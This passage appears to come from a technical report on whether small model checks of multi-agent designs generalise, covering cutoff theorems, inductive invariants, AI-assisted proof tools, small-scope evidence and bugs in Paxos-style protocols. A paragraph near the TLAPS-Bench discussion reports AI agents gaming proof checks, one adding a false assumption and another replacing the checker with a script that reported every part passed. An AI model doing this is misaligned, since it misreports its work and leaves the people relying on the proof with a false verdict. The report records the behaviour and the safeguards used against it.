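Cutoffs for broadcast protocols can be far larger than this. According to the same paper, the worst-case cutoff grows faster than any primitive recursive function of the template's size n. Those functions include 2ⁿ, 2^(2ⁿ) and a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below.

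Few practical designs seem to come near these extremes. The paper reports cutoffs of 2 to 5 for seven applications, including a lock service and a landing protocol for small aircraft. But without the cutoffs, checking any of the seven with more than nine processes took over half an hour, so a direct search would have been a poor way to look for a fault that needs 16 processes to appear.

### Asking whether the answer settles down

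Whether a group of agents can finish its work may depend on the group's size. Suppose agents can finish only by pairing off. A group with an even number of agents can finish, but an odd number always leaves one agent unpaired, so there is no size beyond which all groups behave alike.

*Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (Horn and Sangnier, 2020) studies this question for agents that meet in pairs. It calls B a cutoff if every group of at least B agents has some run that brings all of them to a final state. Such a cutoff may not exist because this requirement is stronger than the one used for safety properties above. Even when one exists, it shows only that the agents can all reach a final state, and doesn't guarantee that they will or that they avoid unsafe states.

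Horn and Sangnier found that a system without a leader has a cutoff exactly when, for some n, groups of n and n + 1 agents can both finish. Any group of at least n² agents can then split into teams of n and n + 1 that finish independently. For example, if teams of three and four can finish, so can nine agents (3 + 3 + 3), ten (3 + 3 + 4), eleven (3 + 4 + 4) and every larger number.

Balasubramanian and colleagues later proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such an n exists. The cutoff may be exponential in the size of the protocol, so a team may know that it exists but be unable to run a check that large.

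A leader makes the question much harder, because only one of the teams can have the leader. Horn and Sangnier proved that the question is still decidable, but the worst-case running time exceeds any fixed tower of exponentials. Many agent deployments have a coordinator, so in this respect they fall under the case with a leader.

### An attack that needs two open sessions

A check can include every agent and still miss an attack because it includes too few sessions between them. Jonathan Millen built a security protocol, called ffgg, to show this. In it, agent A sends a secret to agent B, encrypted so that only B can read it. In *A Necessarily Parallel Attack*, Millen proved that an attacker can obtain the secret, but only when sessions overlap.

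The messages recorded in CPSA's *The ffgg Protocol*, an example file for a protocol analysis tool, show how this works. At the start of a session, B sends two fresh random numbers without encrypting them. A replies with both numbers and the secret, encrypted for B. B checks only that the first number is the one it issued for that session. It then sends the first two items back unencrypted, along with an encrypted message that contains the second item, the third and the first, in that order. An attacker who controls the network can use this as follows:

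1. The attacker opens two sessions with B. The first number in one session is p, and the first number in the other is q.
2. The attacker tells A that B's two numbers are p and q. A encrypts p, q and the secret for B.
3. The attacker delivers this message to the session that expects p. B accepts it and returns an encrypted message containing q, the secret and p.
4. The attacker delivers that message to the session that expects q. B accepts it and sends the first two items back unencrypted. The second is the secret.

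A's message has to contain both p and q, so B must have opened both sessions before A replied, and both must still be waiting for an answer. If B always finishes one session before starting another, the attack fails, however many sessions B runs in total. Checking a model in which B handles one request at a time would therefore not find the attack, even with 2,000 other agents in the model.

Agents that delegate work may well have several exchanges open with the same agent, and a reply meant for one exchange could be accepted in another. A model of such a system needs to include at least two agents with at least two exchanges open between them.

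### Warning signs in a design

A team can tell that some checks are too small without calculating a cutoff. Certain features of a design set a minimum size for the check, and the team can find most of these features by looking for numbers in the rules, the property being checked and the environment.

| Feature | Example | Fewest agents that can show the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Agents can transfer spending limits, and 1,024 units in one place are dangerous | 1,024, if each agent starts with one unit |
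| A property that counts agents | At most 50 agents hold production credentials | 51 |
| A fixed voting threshold | Twelve approvals release a build, even a faulty one | 12, if each agent votes once |
| A quorum that no longer fits the group | Any seven agents can decide, a rule written for a group of 12 | 14 |
| A resource that runs out | A lock service accepts 500 connections, and agents it refuses go ahead without a lock | 501, if each agent opens one connection |

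The flaw in the quorum example is easy to miss because the rule was correct when somebody wrote it and became unsafe only as the group grew. In a group of 12 or 13, any two sets of seven agents share at least one member, so the group can't approve two conflicting builds if no agent votes twice. In a group of 14, two separate sets of seven can each approve a different build, even though the rule and the existing agents haven't changed.

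The sizes in the table are minimums, and a design that passes a check at one of them can still fail with more agents. The example with the two loops shows that a threshold may not appear anywhere in the design. The number 16 isn't in its rules, which contain only a loop with three positions and another with five.

A team can often avoid checking hundreds of agents by lowering the numbers in the model. If the dangerous amount is 4 units instead of 1,024, four agents reach it in three handovers. If any two agents can decide, a rule that was safe for three agents fails with four. A counterexample in the smaller model usually reveals the same fault in the full-size design. A pass is weaker evidence, because the design may depend on the particular numbers, as the design with the loops does.

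Replacing a count with a free choice gives a stronger result. If the modelled lock service may refuse any connection at any time, the model covers a service with any number of connections, and two agents are enough to show what happens when an agent goes ahead without a lock. But a free choice can also cause false alarms. If the pooling model let agents gain authority without taking it from anyone, it would report a violation for a deployment of 1,000 agents, even though the fixed total of authority makes a violation impossible there.

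Agents built on language models may also respond to the number of messages they receive, even when no rule mentions that number. For example, an agent might delete the lock only after five other agents have told it that the lock is stale. This threshold would appear in neither the prompts nor the formal model, and it could change with the wording of the messages. A formal model that lets the agent delete the lock at any time covers this case too.

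## Proving a property for every number of agents from small cases

The cutoff theorems cover only certain families of designs, but a team can also try to prove its own design safe for any number of agents. A good first step is to check a system of two or three agents and look for a condition that holds in every state it can reach. The team then restates the condition for any number of agents and proves that it holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. Such a condition, called an inductive invariant, holds throughout every run, however long. If no unsafe state satisfies it, the design is safe.

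### The lock with any number of agents

In every state that the two-agent lock model can reach, an agent is deploying exactly when the lock file contains its name. For any number of agents, the condition is

for every agent i: i is deploying ⇔ the file names i

This rules out two agents deploying at once. If agents i and j were both deploying, the file would contain both names, but it holds at most one.

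At the start, every agent is waiting and the file is empty, so the condition holds. Now suppose it holds and some agent i takes a step. The model allows three kinds of step:

- **Agent i takes the lock.** The file must be empty, so by the condition no agent is deploying. Afterwards i is deploying and the file names i. The other agents have not moved, so none of them is deploying, and the file names none of them.
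- **Agent i releases the lock.** Agent i was deploying, so the file named i and no other agent was deploying. Afterwards no agent is deploying and the file is empty.
- **Agent i finishes its report and waits.** Agent i was not deploying before the step and is not deploying after it, and the file stays the same.

The argument never uses the number of agents, so it covers 2,000 as well as two.

The same condition shows that the modelled agents never deadlock. If the file names an agent, that agent is deploying and can release the lock. If the file is empty, any waiting agent can take the lock and any reporting agent can finish. The cutoff theorem for deadlock would have required checking four agents. Neither argument shows that every agent gets its turn.

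### A condition that works for two agents but not for three

Restating a fact about two agents for any number of agents can easily introduce a mistake. In the two-agent lock, the file is empty whenever neither A nor B is deploying, and every step preserves this. An engineer might extend this to all pairs as "if neither of two agents is deploying, the file is empty." With three agents, the extended claim holds at the start but fails after one step. When C takes the lock, the file contains C's name even though neither A nor B is deploying.

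The correct version is "if no agent at all is deploying, the file is empty". The two versions are equivalent when there are only two agents, so a check of two agents cannot distinguish them.

Here the engineer only has to replace a bad guess, but a failed step can also expose a faulty design. The earlier rule for clearing backlogs lets an agent overwrite the name in the file if it sees another agent waiting. Under that rule, every step preserves the original lock condition for two agents but not for three. After B overwrites A's name, the file names B while A is still deploying, so the proof fails at the step that makes the design unsafe.

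### Programs that search for the condition

Few invariants are as easy to guess as the lock condition. *Finding Invariants of Distributed Systems* (Hance, Heule and colleagues) reports that researchers need days to find them for toy systems and months for complex protocols such as Paxos. The paper's program, SWISS, searches through short formulas and uses a solver to test each one for systems of any size. When a formula fails, the solver returns a counterexample, which SWISS uses to reject other candidates quickly.

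One of their examples is a lock that agents pass to each other by message. A counterexample with two agents shows that the condition "no two agents hold the lock" is not enough for a proof. In it, one agent holds the lock while a message giving it to the other is still on its way. The proof works once the condition also requires that no agent holds the lock while such a message exists, and that no two such messages exist at once.

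Hance and colleagues were guided by what they call the "small world" hypothesis, that practical protocols have short invariants. This differs from the small-scope hypothesis, which is about small instances. A human-written invariant for Paxos has ten parts, and searching for all of it at once would still mean considering over 10⁷⁵ candidates. Their tool, SWISS, builds the invariant from smaller pieces instead. It proved Paxos safe in about four hours, or 20 minutes with some guidance from the user, but could not complete the proof for some variants of Paxos in a reasonable time.

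IC3PO, by Goel and Sakallah (2021), in *On Symmetry and Quantification*, learns facts from a small instance and then generalises them. Their example is a toy consensus protocol with three nodes, three values and three quorums (groups of nodes large enough to decide). When the program learns a fact about particular nodes or values, it adds every version obtained by swapping their names, because the protocol treats them all alike. The names in a fact also determine its general form:

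- A fact about one node and all three values becomes "for every node, there is some value such that …".
- A fact about two of the three values becomes "for every two different values, …".

With only two values, "these two" and "all of them" would mean the same thing, as in the lock example. IC3PO includes a procedure to find the smallest instance that yields an invariant for every size. The method relies on the components being interchangeable, and Goel and Sakallah left ordered values and arithmetic to later work.

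Yao, Tao and colleagues built DistAI, which simulates a protocol at several sizes, lists short conditions that hold in all the recorded states, and passes those conditions to a solver. Simulating several sizes helps eliminate conditions that hold only for two agents.

More recent tools let a language model propose the conditions. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one called IC3Syn. A model checker finds a state in a small instance that is one step away from a violation, and works backwards to see whether it has predecessors. The language model then proposes conditions that exclude the state. TLC discards any condition that is false in a reachable state of the instance, and Apalache checks whether steps preserve the remaining conditions.

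Cao and colleagues compared several methods on 29 protocols for tasks such as locking, electing a leader and reaching consensus. Each method had ten minutes per protocol, or two hours for the two hardest.

| Method | Source of the conditions | Protocols solved |
|---|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | Language model, working from particular bad states | 29 of 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash | The same, with a weaker language model | 27 of 29 |
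| IC3PO | Facts learned from a small instance | 26 of 29 |
| Endive | Combinations of parts chosen by an expert | 24 of 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Language model, proposing the whole invariant at once | 23 of 29 |
| SWISS | Search through short formulas | 17 of 29 |

A protocol for committing transactions shows why working from particular states helps. Without IC3Syn, the language model made 44 attempts at an invariant before its time ran out, each with 13 to 26 parts. Many of the parts were correct, but some were too strong, and the solver's counterexample did not show which ones. For example, the model often assumed that the coordinator aborts only if some node has not voted yes, which is false if a node votes yes and then crashes. IC3Syn found an invariant in 171 seconds with two calls to the language model.

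An invariant that holds for a small instance may still fail for a larger one, as the lock example showed. Cao and colleagues therefore proved all 29 invariants for unbounded systems in TLAPS, a program that checks TLA+ proofs. AI agents wrote most of these proofs. The hardest protocol, which MongoDB uses to change the members of a group of servers, needed a proof of more than 3,000 lines, none of them written directly by a person.

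### Searching backwards from the unsafe states

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) presents a method that does not require guessing a condition. The method starts with a formula that describes the set of unsafe states for any number of agents, such as "some two agents are deploying". It then repeatedly adds every state that can reach the set in one step. If the set comes to include a starting state, the system is unsafe for some number of agents. If the set stops growing without including one, the system is safe for every number.

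On the repaired lock, a search of this kind ends quickly:

1. The set begins with all states in which two agents are deploying.
2. The second agent must have just taken the lock. This adds states in which one agent is deploying, another is waiting, and the file is empty.
3. The waiting agent may have just finished a report. This adds states in which one agent is deploying, another is reporting, and the file is empty.
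4. To enter any of these states from outside the set, some agent would have to release the lock while another was deploying. But then two agents were deploying, and the set already contains those states.

No agent is deploying at the start, so the lock is safe for any number of agents. The states outside the final set also form an inductive invariant: no two agents are deploying at once, and no agent is deploying while the file is empty.

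Felli and colleagues give the example of robots attacking a position defended by a cannon, where each blast is certain to hit only one of the robots at its target. If the cannon follows a good plan, a single robot never gets through, so a check with one attacker would pass, but two robots that move together might get through.

They prove that the search always ends if the agents' rules and the description of the unsafe states have a restricted form they call local. Their method needs no cutoff, unlike Kouvaros and Lomuscio's, but it checks only safety properties, not statements about what agents know. Their tool, SAFE, gives engineers a web interface for describing the agents and passes the model to an existing model checker.

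### Removing one agent at a time

A team can also prove a cutoff for its own design. *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic* (Lotan, Frenkel and Shoham, 2024) describes a method in which an engineer writes a rule for removing one agent and adjusting the rest of the state. A solver then checks, for every system with more than k agents, that the smaller system begins in a valid starting state, that it matches each step of the larger one or stays where it is, and that any violation survives the removal. A violation with 2,000 agents then implies one with 1,999, and so on down to k, so checking systems of up to k agents is enough.

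One of their examples resembles a coordinator whose agents delegate work to further agents. The nodes form a tree, and each node finishes only after all its children have reported to it. The root must not finish while any other node is still working. Suppose the root finishes while some node X is still working. The engineer can remove any node except the root and X, route messages around it, and the violation remains. Repeating this leaves only the root and X, so the cutoff is 2.

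An ordinary proof with an inductive invariant fails for this tree because the logic these solvers use cannot exclude infinite trees. In some infinite trees, the root has infinitely many nodes below it but no direct children, so it can finish at once. Removing one node at a time avoids the problem because it applies only to finite trees.

Lotan and colleagues proved cutoffs for seven other examples, including 3 nodes for a token that travels along a list. The cutoffs for a toy consensus protocol were 2 values, 2 quorums and 4 nodes. Every solver run took under ten seconds, but the engineer still had to invent the removal rule. The cutoff for a lock server was 2, but the removal rule needed an invariant already strong enough to prove safety, so the method saved no work.

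### How much AI has reduced the cost of proofs

Proofs used to take so much work that there was good reason to stop after checking small cases. Hance and colleagues cite a project that spent 3.7 person-years building and verifying two distributed systems, including their code. AI agents now write some proofs about protocol models in hours.

*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on TLA+ specifications of real systems and protocols. The agents received a specification and a property, and had to find the invariant and write the whole proof. Cheng and colleagues removed tasks that had become too easy, which left 70 properties from 12 specifications. They counted a property as proved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

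| Language model and effort setting | Properties proved | Cost of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 31 of 70 | $329 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 30 of 70 | $1,086 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 25 of 70 | $98 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum | 15 of 70 | $5,602 |

GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $11 per proved property at maximum effort and $4 at low effort, including failed attempts. It proved all 15 properties, including some liveness properties, of a protocol that keeps processors' memory caches consistent. For etcd, a widely used data store, it proved that no two servers lead in the same term, but it did not prove that committed entries survive. No model proved that the Wildfire cache protocol follows its memory rules.

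Most failed attempts ended in an incomplete proof. Often the agent had not found a strong enough invariant, or had proved useful facts without connecting them to the property. On one specification of the coordination service ZooKeeper, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines but failed to prove two properties about leadership. GPT-6 Astra proved both with a much simpler invariant, which treats a recorded vote and an acknowledgement in transit as the same kind of support for a leader.

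Agents do better when people have already stated the intermediate results. The system in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) proved all 217 targeted lemmas about Rust's standard libraries without human help during the proofs.

In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) had an agent develop a new consensus protocol and prove a model of it safe in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. This took around 24 hours and cost about $199, and 91% of the tokens went to modelling and proof. The researchers had first prepared a library of definitions and example proofs, so a team without one would probably spend more.

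Burgelin and colleagues report that the program in *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026) invents protocols and model-checks them with at most four processes. According to the paper, finding a protocol that works for any number of processes is a challenge for its method.

A team that relies on an AI-written proof has to protect the proof checker from the agent. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, one agent added a false assumption that let it prove anything. Another replaced the checker with a script that reported that all 214 parts of the proof had passed. Cheng and colleagues therefore keep the specification read-only and recheck each proof in a fresh environment.

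For a rule as simple as the lock, the effort of a proof is no longer a good reason to stop at two agents. Engineers can write the proof by hand in half a page, and several of these tools solve similar locks within minutes. For a detailed model with retries, recovery and message queues, a team should still try for a proof, but the best result on Cheng and colleagues' benchmark suggests that it may well fail. Tools can make it easier to move from a check to a proof. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), the tool Veil combines bounded model checking, automatic solvers and hand-written proofs in Lean, although as of March 2026 it had no built-in support for liveness.

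### What the lock proof assumes about real agents

The proof for any number of agents still applies only to the model. The lock proof covers three kinds of step, but a real agent may take a fourth. For example, it might delete the name in the file while another agent is deploying, which would break the condition.

The proof does show what the software around the agents must enforce. The software must block deployments without the lock and let only the agent named in the file clear the name, and only once that agent has stopped deploying. Before clearing the lock of an agent that seems to have crashed, an operator must make sure its deployment has stopped.

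People also have to check that the model and the property express what they intended. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which describes work done partly with a coding agent, leaves this check to human reviewers. Such checks can find mistakes. Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in the specifications while preparing their benchmark. In one case, a model of MongoDB's transactions wrongly let a transaction use two routers with different timestamps. The original model checking had used only one router, so it could not find the error.

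A proof can also be correct but leave out the part of the system that fails. Burgelin and colleagues' agent found such a flaw in Bodega, a published consensus protocol. If a request times out, Bodega's client software resends it with a new identifier, so the servers may carry out the same write twice even though they agree on the order of all requests. An agent that retries a deployment after a timeout could likewise release the same software twice, even if it takes the lock correctly each time.

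## How much a clean small check counts without a theorem

Without a cutoff or a proof, a clean check of two agents is evidence about a deployment of 2,000 only to the extent that the deployment's faults also show up in small systems. Daniel Jackson, who designed Alloy, relies on the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most bugs have small counterexamples, so a search of every small case will probably find a given bug.

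This is a claim about how errors are distributed, and it allows exceptions. Regehr describes one exception, a class of bugs in hard-to-reach parts of a program.

Jackson's argument starts from the fact that no algorithm can fully analyse every design engineers can write in a language like Alloy, so a tool has to leave some cases out. Random simulation tries too few cases to find subtle flaws, but even a small scope contains a huge number of cases. With five agents, the relation "who may send messages to whom" has 25 possible links and so about 33 million possible values. A design with five such relations has about 10³⁷ states, enough that most kinds of mistake have a chance to appear.

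Jackson also points to Alloy case studies in which engineers repeated an analysis at several scopes and found that a small scope would have revealed every bug they discovered. Those findings leave out any bugs that appeared at none of the scopes they checked.

### Faults planted in data structures

Researchers can test the hypothesis by planting faults in a correct program and counting how many a small search finds. Marinov, Andoni and colleagues did this with ten data structures in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* (2003). They made 205 to 297 faulty copies of each, called mutants, through small edits such as changing "<" to "<=" or swapping one variable for another. Their tool Korat then generated every valid input up to a chosen size. A mutant counted as caught if its result differed from the original's, or if it damaged the data structure or ran out of time or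 memory.

When a search tree implementation was tested on trees with up to two nodes, the tests caught 70% of the 272 mutants. Size 5 was enough to run every line and branch of the code, and caught 98.5%. Size 6 caught two more mutants and size 7 caught no more, so Marinov and colleagues concluded that size 6 was needed to catch every detectable fault.

A search can run every line of a program and still miss a fault, as one mutant shows. To delete an element, the program uses a loop to walk down a branch of a tree. The mutant's loop goes back to the top of the branch on each pass, which makes no difference if the loop runs only once. The tree needs at least five nodes for the loop to run a second time, and when it does, the mutant never stops.

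The share of mutants caught at small sizes varied widely between data structures.

| Data structure | Caught at size 2 | Caught at size 3 | Caught at largest size tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 98.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% (size 7) |
| Search tree | 69.9% | 79.8% | 99.3% (size 7) |
| Heap stored in an array | 43.8% | 69.7% | 96.7% (size 7) |
| Disjoint sets | 30.5% | 88.5% | 95.1% (size 5) |
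| Red-black tree | 28.7% | 61.1% | 89.8% (size 7) |

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no input can catch them and the last column need not reach 100%. But for five of the ten structures, the detection rate was still rising at the largest size tested, and nobody knows how many more faults a larger size would have caught.

Marinov and colleagues also compared exhaustive testing with random testing. For each structure, they used all inputs up to a given size and an equal number of random inputs from a range that extended one size higher. The random inputs caught fewer mutants for five structures, more for two and the same number for three. This gives a team some reason to search all small cases before putting the same effort into random simulations of slightly larger groups.

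### Faults planted in logic programs

In *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment in a different kind of language. An answer-set program is a list of logical rules, and a solver finds the solutions that satisfy them. Oetsch and colleagues took benchmark programs from a solver competition, created up to 300 single-edit mutants of each, and measured input size by the number of different constants. In a graph-colouring problem, the constants are the nodes and the colours.

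Small inputs caught most of the mutants, but the share caught often jumped at a particular input size. For graph colouring, it rose from 43% with three constants to 95% with four. For a labyrinth puzzle, it rose from 7% with seven constants to 94% with eight. A clean result just below the jump would have been almost no evidence that the program was correct.

When the catch rate stopped rising, Oetsch and colleagues took this as a hint that the remaining mutants were equivalent to the original, then examined the survivors by hand. The hint alone can mislead because the rate can level off and then rise again. On a problem about leaks in a hydraulic system, it was 65% with four and five constants, 78% with six and seven, and 83% with eight. Similarly, a team that finds nothing new after adding a third agent may still find something with a fourth.

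They also found a rough guide to the right size. The programs needed a few more constants than the number they already mentioned plus the largest number of different variables in any one rule. By analogy, an engineer could check at least as many agents as any one rule refers to. The rule for clearing backlogs refers to three agents (the one that overwrites the file, the one that holds the lock and another that is waiting), and it fails with three. But the rule for pooling authority refers to only two and fails at 1,024, so the number of agents a rule refers to is at best a minimum.

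No general theorem can replace such guides. Oetsch and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and size, whether passing all tests up to that size guarantees that the program is correct. The result holds even for a very simple class of programs without negation.

Both experiments recognised errors by comparing each mutant with the correct original, which a team with a new design doesn't have. A 2025 re-evaluation of the answer-set results instead used test oracles, which are procedures that check whether an output is right. Small inputs still exposed a high proportion of errors, but the results depended on the benchmark, and reliable scores required a suitable oracle. In model checking, the property serves as the oracle, which is why TLC could not report livelocks in the *TraceFix* protocols.

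### 198 failures in working systems

Planted faults may differ from the ones engineers make and miss. For *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied 198 user-reported failures, randomly sampled from the severe ones in the bug trackers of five widely used distributed systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They worked out the smallest number of machines, or nodes, that each failure needs, and the smallest number of input events, such as a client writing a file, a service starting or a node becoming unreachable.

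| Limit | Failures that need no more nodes than this | Failures that need no more input events than this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 23% |
| 2 | 84% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% |

One failure in HDFS, which stores copies of files on several machines, requires three events. A user uploads a block of data, and the coordinating node records that version 100 of the block needs a second copy. The user then adds to the block, which becomes version 101, but the record still refers to version 100. When a second storage node starts, the coordinating node sends the first storage node a request to copy version 100 to it. The first storage node rejects the request because it holds version 101, so the data stays on one machine.

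The order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event. This favours model checking, which tries every order. Of all failures, 74% were certain to happen once the right events occurred in the right order, whatever their exact timing.

All but one of the failures needed fewer than ten nodes, and the exception involved more than 1,024 client connections. Yuan and colleagues advise that people model checking such systems "need to check no more than three nodes".

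### What a clean result does to the odds

Suppose that 30% of designs like the team's contain a flaw that matters at full size. Out of 1,000 such designs, 300 are flawed and 700 are sound. If a small check catches 98% of the flawed designs, the other six pass along with the 700 sound ones, so about 0.8% of the designs that pass are flawed (6 of 706). If it catches only 60%, 120 flawed designs pass, and the share rises to about 15% (120 of 820).

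In general, if p is the chance of a flaw before the check and s is the chance that the check catches a flawed design, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

| Chance that the check catches a flawed design | Chance of a flaw after a clean result, starting from 30% | The same, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| 84% | 6.4% | 27% |
| 60% | 15% | 48% |

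The team checked two agents, so its figure is 84% even if agents fail exactly as those five systems did. The remaining risk is then 6.4%, over seven times what it would be with three agents. For a model as small as the lock, adding the third agent takes almost no extra computation.

Limiting the number of input events further reduces the share of failures the check can catch. If the check covers at most two nodes and three input events, it could miss as many as 26% of the failures, because 16% need more nodes and 10% need more events. The remaining risk would then be 10%. A team can't infer the event limit from its step count, because one input event may set off many steps in a model.

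The 98% is also an estimate from a sample of 198 failures. About four of them needed more than three nodes, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 95% to 99%. If the true share is 95%, the risk after a clean check of three nodes is 2%.

The 30% is only an assumption. Teaching slides on the Alloy website list "most assertions are wrong" as an observation about design analysis, which would put the starting chance of a flaw in a first draft above 50%. In the *TraceFix* experiment, 18 of 48 first drafts (38%) failed, counting only flaws that TLC could find.

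Teams usually repair a design until it passes, which calls for a different calculation. Suppose a draft has five separate flaws and the small check has a 98% chance of revealing each one. After the team repairs the flaws it finds, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If the check has a 60% chance of revealing each flaw, the chance that at least one remains is 92%. A design that needed many repairs may therefore deserve less trust than one that passed at the first attempt, although both end with the same clean result.

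### Whether the samples favour small failures

Yuan and colleagues sampled only failures that developers had confirmed and resolved. A failure that needs 500 machines is harder to diagnose, so it may never enter such a sample. But for this bias to explain the whole gap between 98% and 60%, failures that need more than three nodes would have to be about 33 times less likely to enter the sample than the rest. That seems implausible for well-maintained projects, so if as few as 60% of failures among AI agents needed three or fewer agents, that would probably reflect a real difference between agents and databases.

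These systems had also been thoroughly tested before users encountered the failures. If tests on small set-ups had already removed many small faults, small faults would have made up even more than 98% of all the original faults.

Failures that nobody has noticed are harder to allow for. *PROBE* (2026) collected 2,457 known bugs from 20 code repositories and used the rate of fixes to estimate that people would fix 5,200 to 5,900 bugs within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. The known bugs were therefore only 26% to 47% of the estimated totals. *PROBE* also found that AI coding agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix, which suggests that the bugs in any collection depend on who was looking.

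The search method can make bugs look easier to find than they are. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) tests a similar idea on programs that compute large arrays of numbers: a bug usually corrupts many positions in the output, so checking a few is enough. Of 226 bugs found, 218 showed at the first position the tool sampled. The two rarest affected about 0.3% and 0.1% of positions. A guided search found them after checking 32 and 1,289 positions, respectively, while a search in plain order had checked 668 and 9,083 without finding them. With only the plain search, the sample would have lacked these two bugs and appeared to support the hypothesis more strongly.

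Another doubt is that planted faults may not resemble real bugs, because each is a single small edit. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) tried to rebuild real bugs from such edits and found that 20% of the non-trivial bugs needed more than 20 edits. This weakens the fault-planting studies less than it might seem, because a mistake that takes 20 edits to reproduce, such as forgetting a whole case, can still cause a failure with two agents.

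Reproducing a known failure is also easier than finding an unknown one. Yuan and colleagues reproduced 73 of the failures by hand and analysed the others from reports, logs and code, so they knew which events to look for. The failures had typically first appeared on large clusters, where workloads and faults are more varied. A model checker can search without knowing which events cause a failure, but it tries only the events in its model. Starting a service was necessary for 58% of the failures, an unreachable node for 24%, a configuration change for 23% and adding a node for 15%.

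The lock model contains none of these events. Leaving out just service starts would hide 58% of the failures from a check, however many nodes it included. That puts s at 42%, so a clean check lowers the 30% starting risk only to 20%. The team would do better to let its two or three agents start, crash and rejoin in the model before adding a tenth agent.

### Finding the figure for AI agents

None of these samples includes agents built on language models, so the share of such agents' flaws that a small check would reveal is unknown. The calculation assumes 60% to show how much its result depends on that share.

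One reason to expect a high share is that agents coordinate through locks, messages and retries, as databases do. Another is that TLC found familiar faults in the *TraceFix* protocols, such as two agents each waiting for something the other held. But all 198 failures depended only on which operations happened and in what order, not on the particular contents of users' data, and agents act on what they read. A persuasive note or a full context window can change an agent's next step, and some such changes may become likely only when many agents are writing.

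To estimate the share, researchers could collect failures from large deployments of agents and find the smallest system that shows each one. Engineers would have to write the formal models and properties before anyone saw the failures, because it is easy to add a missing action to a model afterwards. Each failure would then go into one of three groups:

- The small check reveals it.
- The model reveals it, but only with more agents or more steps.
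- The model cannot represent it, or the property does not count it as a violation.

The share is the size of the first group divided by the total. The last group belongs in the total because small checks don't reveal those failures either. If teams have already fixed the flaws that small checks revealed, the researchers must count those flaws too, or the share will be too low.

Reviewers should search a random sample of complete logs for failures, because reported incidents would leave out any that nobody noticed. They would also need a strict definition of failure. In *PROBE*, an AI agent and a person separately reviewed 100 of the bug records. The agent rejected 17 and the person 12, but only six records were rejected by both. Yuan, Luo and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Production Failures in Distributed Data-intensive Systems*, published their diagnosis of each failure, with instructions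 for the ones they had reproduced, so that others can check their judgements, and a study of agents could do the same.

Reproducing failures would take more work than it did for databases, because an agent may act differently each time it sees the same prompt. If a failure occurs in 1% of small runs, researchers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. They should therefore record how often each failure occurs at each size, as well as the smallest size at which it occurs.

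If a small check would reveal 60% of failures, the chance that it would reveal all of ten independent failures would be 0.6%, so ten out of ten would be strong evidence that the true share is higher. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is at least 95% takes 59 failures without an exception, and showing that it is at least 98% takes 149. The failures should come from many deployments built on different frameworks, because 149 failures with one common cause would count as little more than one.

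## Bugs that bounded checks missed

The histories of four well-known designs for coordinating groups of computers show how an error gets past a particular check, which statistics about many failures don't show. Egalitarian Paxos, DynamoDB, Chord and Raft each contained a serious error that the designers had missed. A model checker found the one in DynamoDB. A person worked out the counterexample for each of the other three, and a tool then confirmed two of them.

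### Egalitarian Paxos: three replicas and 24 steps

Many services keep copies of their data on several computers, called replicas, so they can keep running if one crashes. The replicas must carry out conflicting commands in the same order. If one command sets a price to $5 and another sets it to $8, replicas that run them in different orders end up with different prices.

In most protocols, a leader decides the order of commands. In Egalitarian Paxos, published in 2013, any replica can take charge of a command, and the replicas then agree on its dependencies, the commands that must run before it. The protocol has a TLA+ specification. *Making Democracy Work* (Ryabinin, Gotsman and Sutra, 2025) reports that the 2013 paper has more than 500 citations and that the protocol inspired a new way of handling transactions in the database Cassandra.

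In *On the correctness of Egalitarian Paxos*, Sutra (2019) showed that two replicas can commit different dependencies for the same command. The bug is in how replicas take over from each other. If the replica in charge of a command seems to have failed, another one starts a recovery under a higher number, called a ballot. It asks a majority of the replicas how they last voted and adopts the vote from the highest ballot. Each replica therefore has to remember both the latest ballot it has joined and the ballot in which it last voted, but the TLA+ specification and the published program stored only one number for both.

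In Sutra's counterexample, replica P3 proposes command c1 and replica P1 proposes c2. The table shows the votes on c2's dependencies, with the stored ballot number in brackets.

| Steps | What happens | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | P3 takes over c2 in ballot 1 and votes that it depends on c1 | no vote yet | no vote yet | c1 (1) |
| 8–14 | P2 takes over in ballot 2, and P1 and P2 vote for no dependencies | none (2) | none (2) | c1 (1) |
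| 15–16 | P1 starts ballot 3, and P3 joins it without voting again | none (2) | none (2) | c1 (3) |
| 17–22 | P1 starts ballot 4 with P3 and adopts the vote with the highest number | c1 (4) | none (2) | c1 (4) |
| 23–24 | P1 and P2 commit | commits c1 | commits none | c1 (4) |

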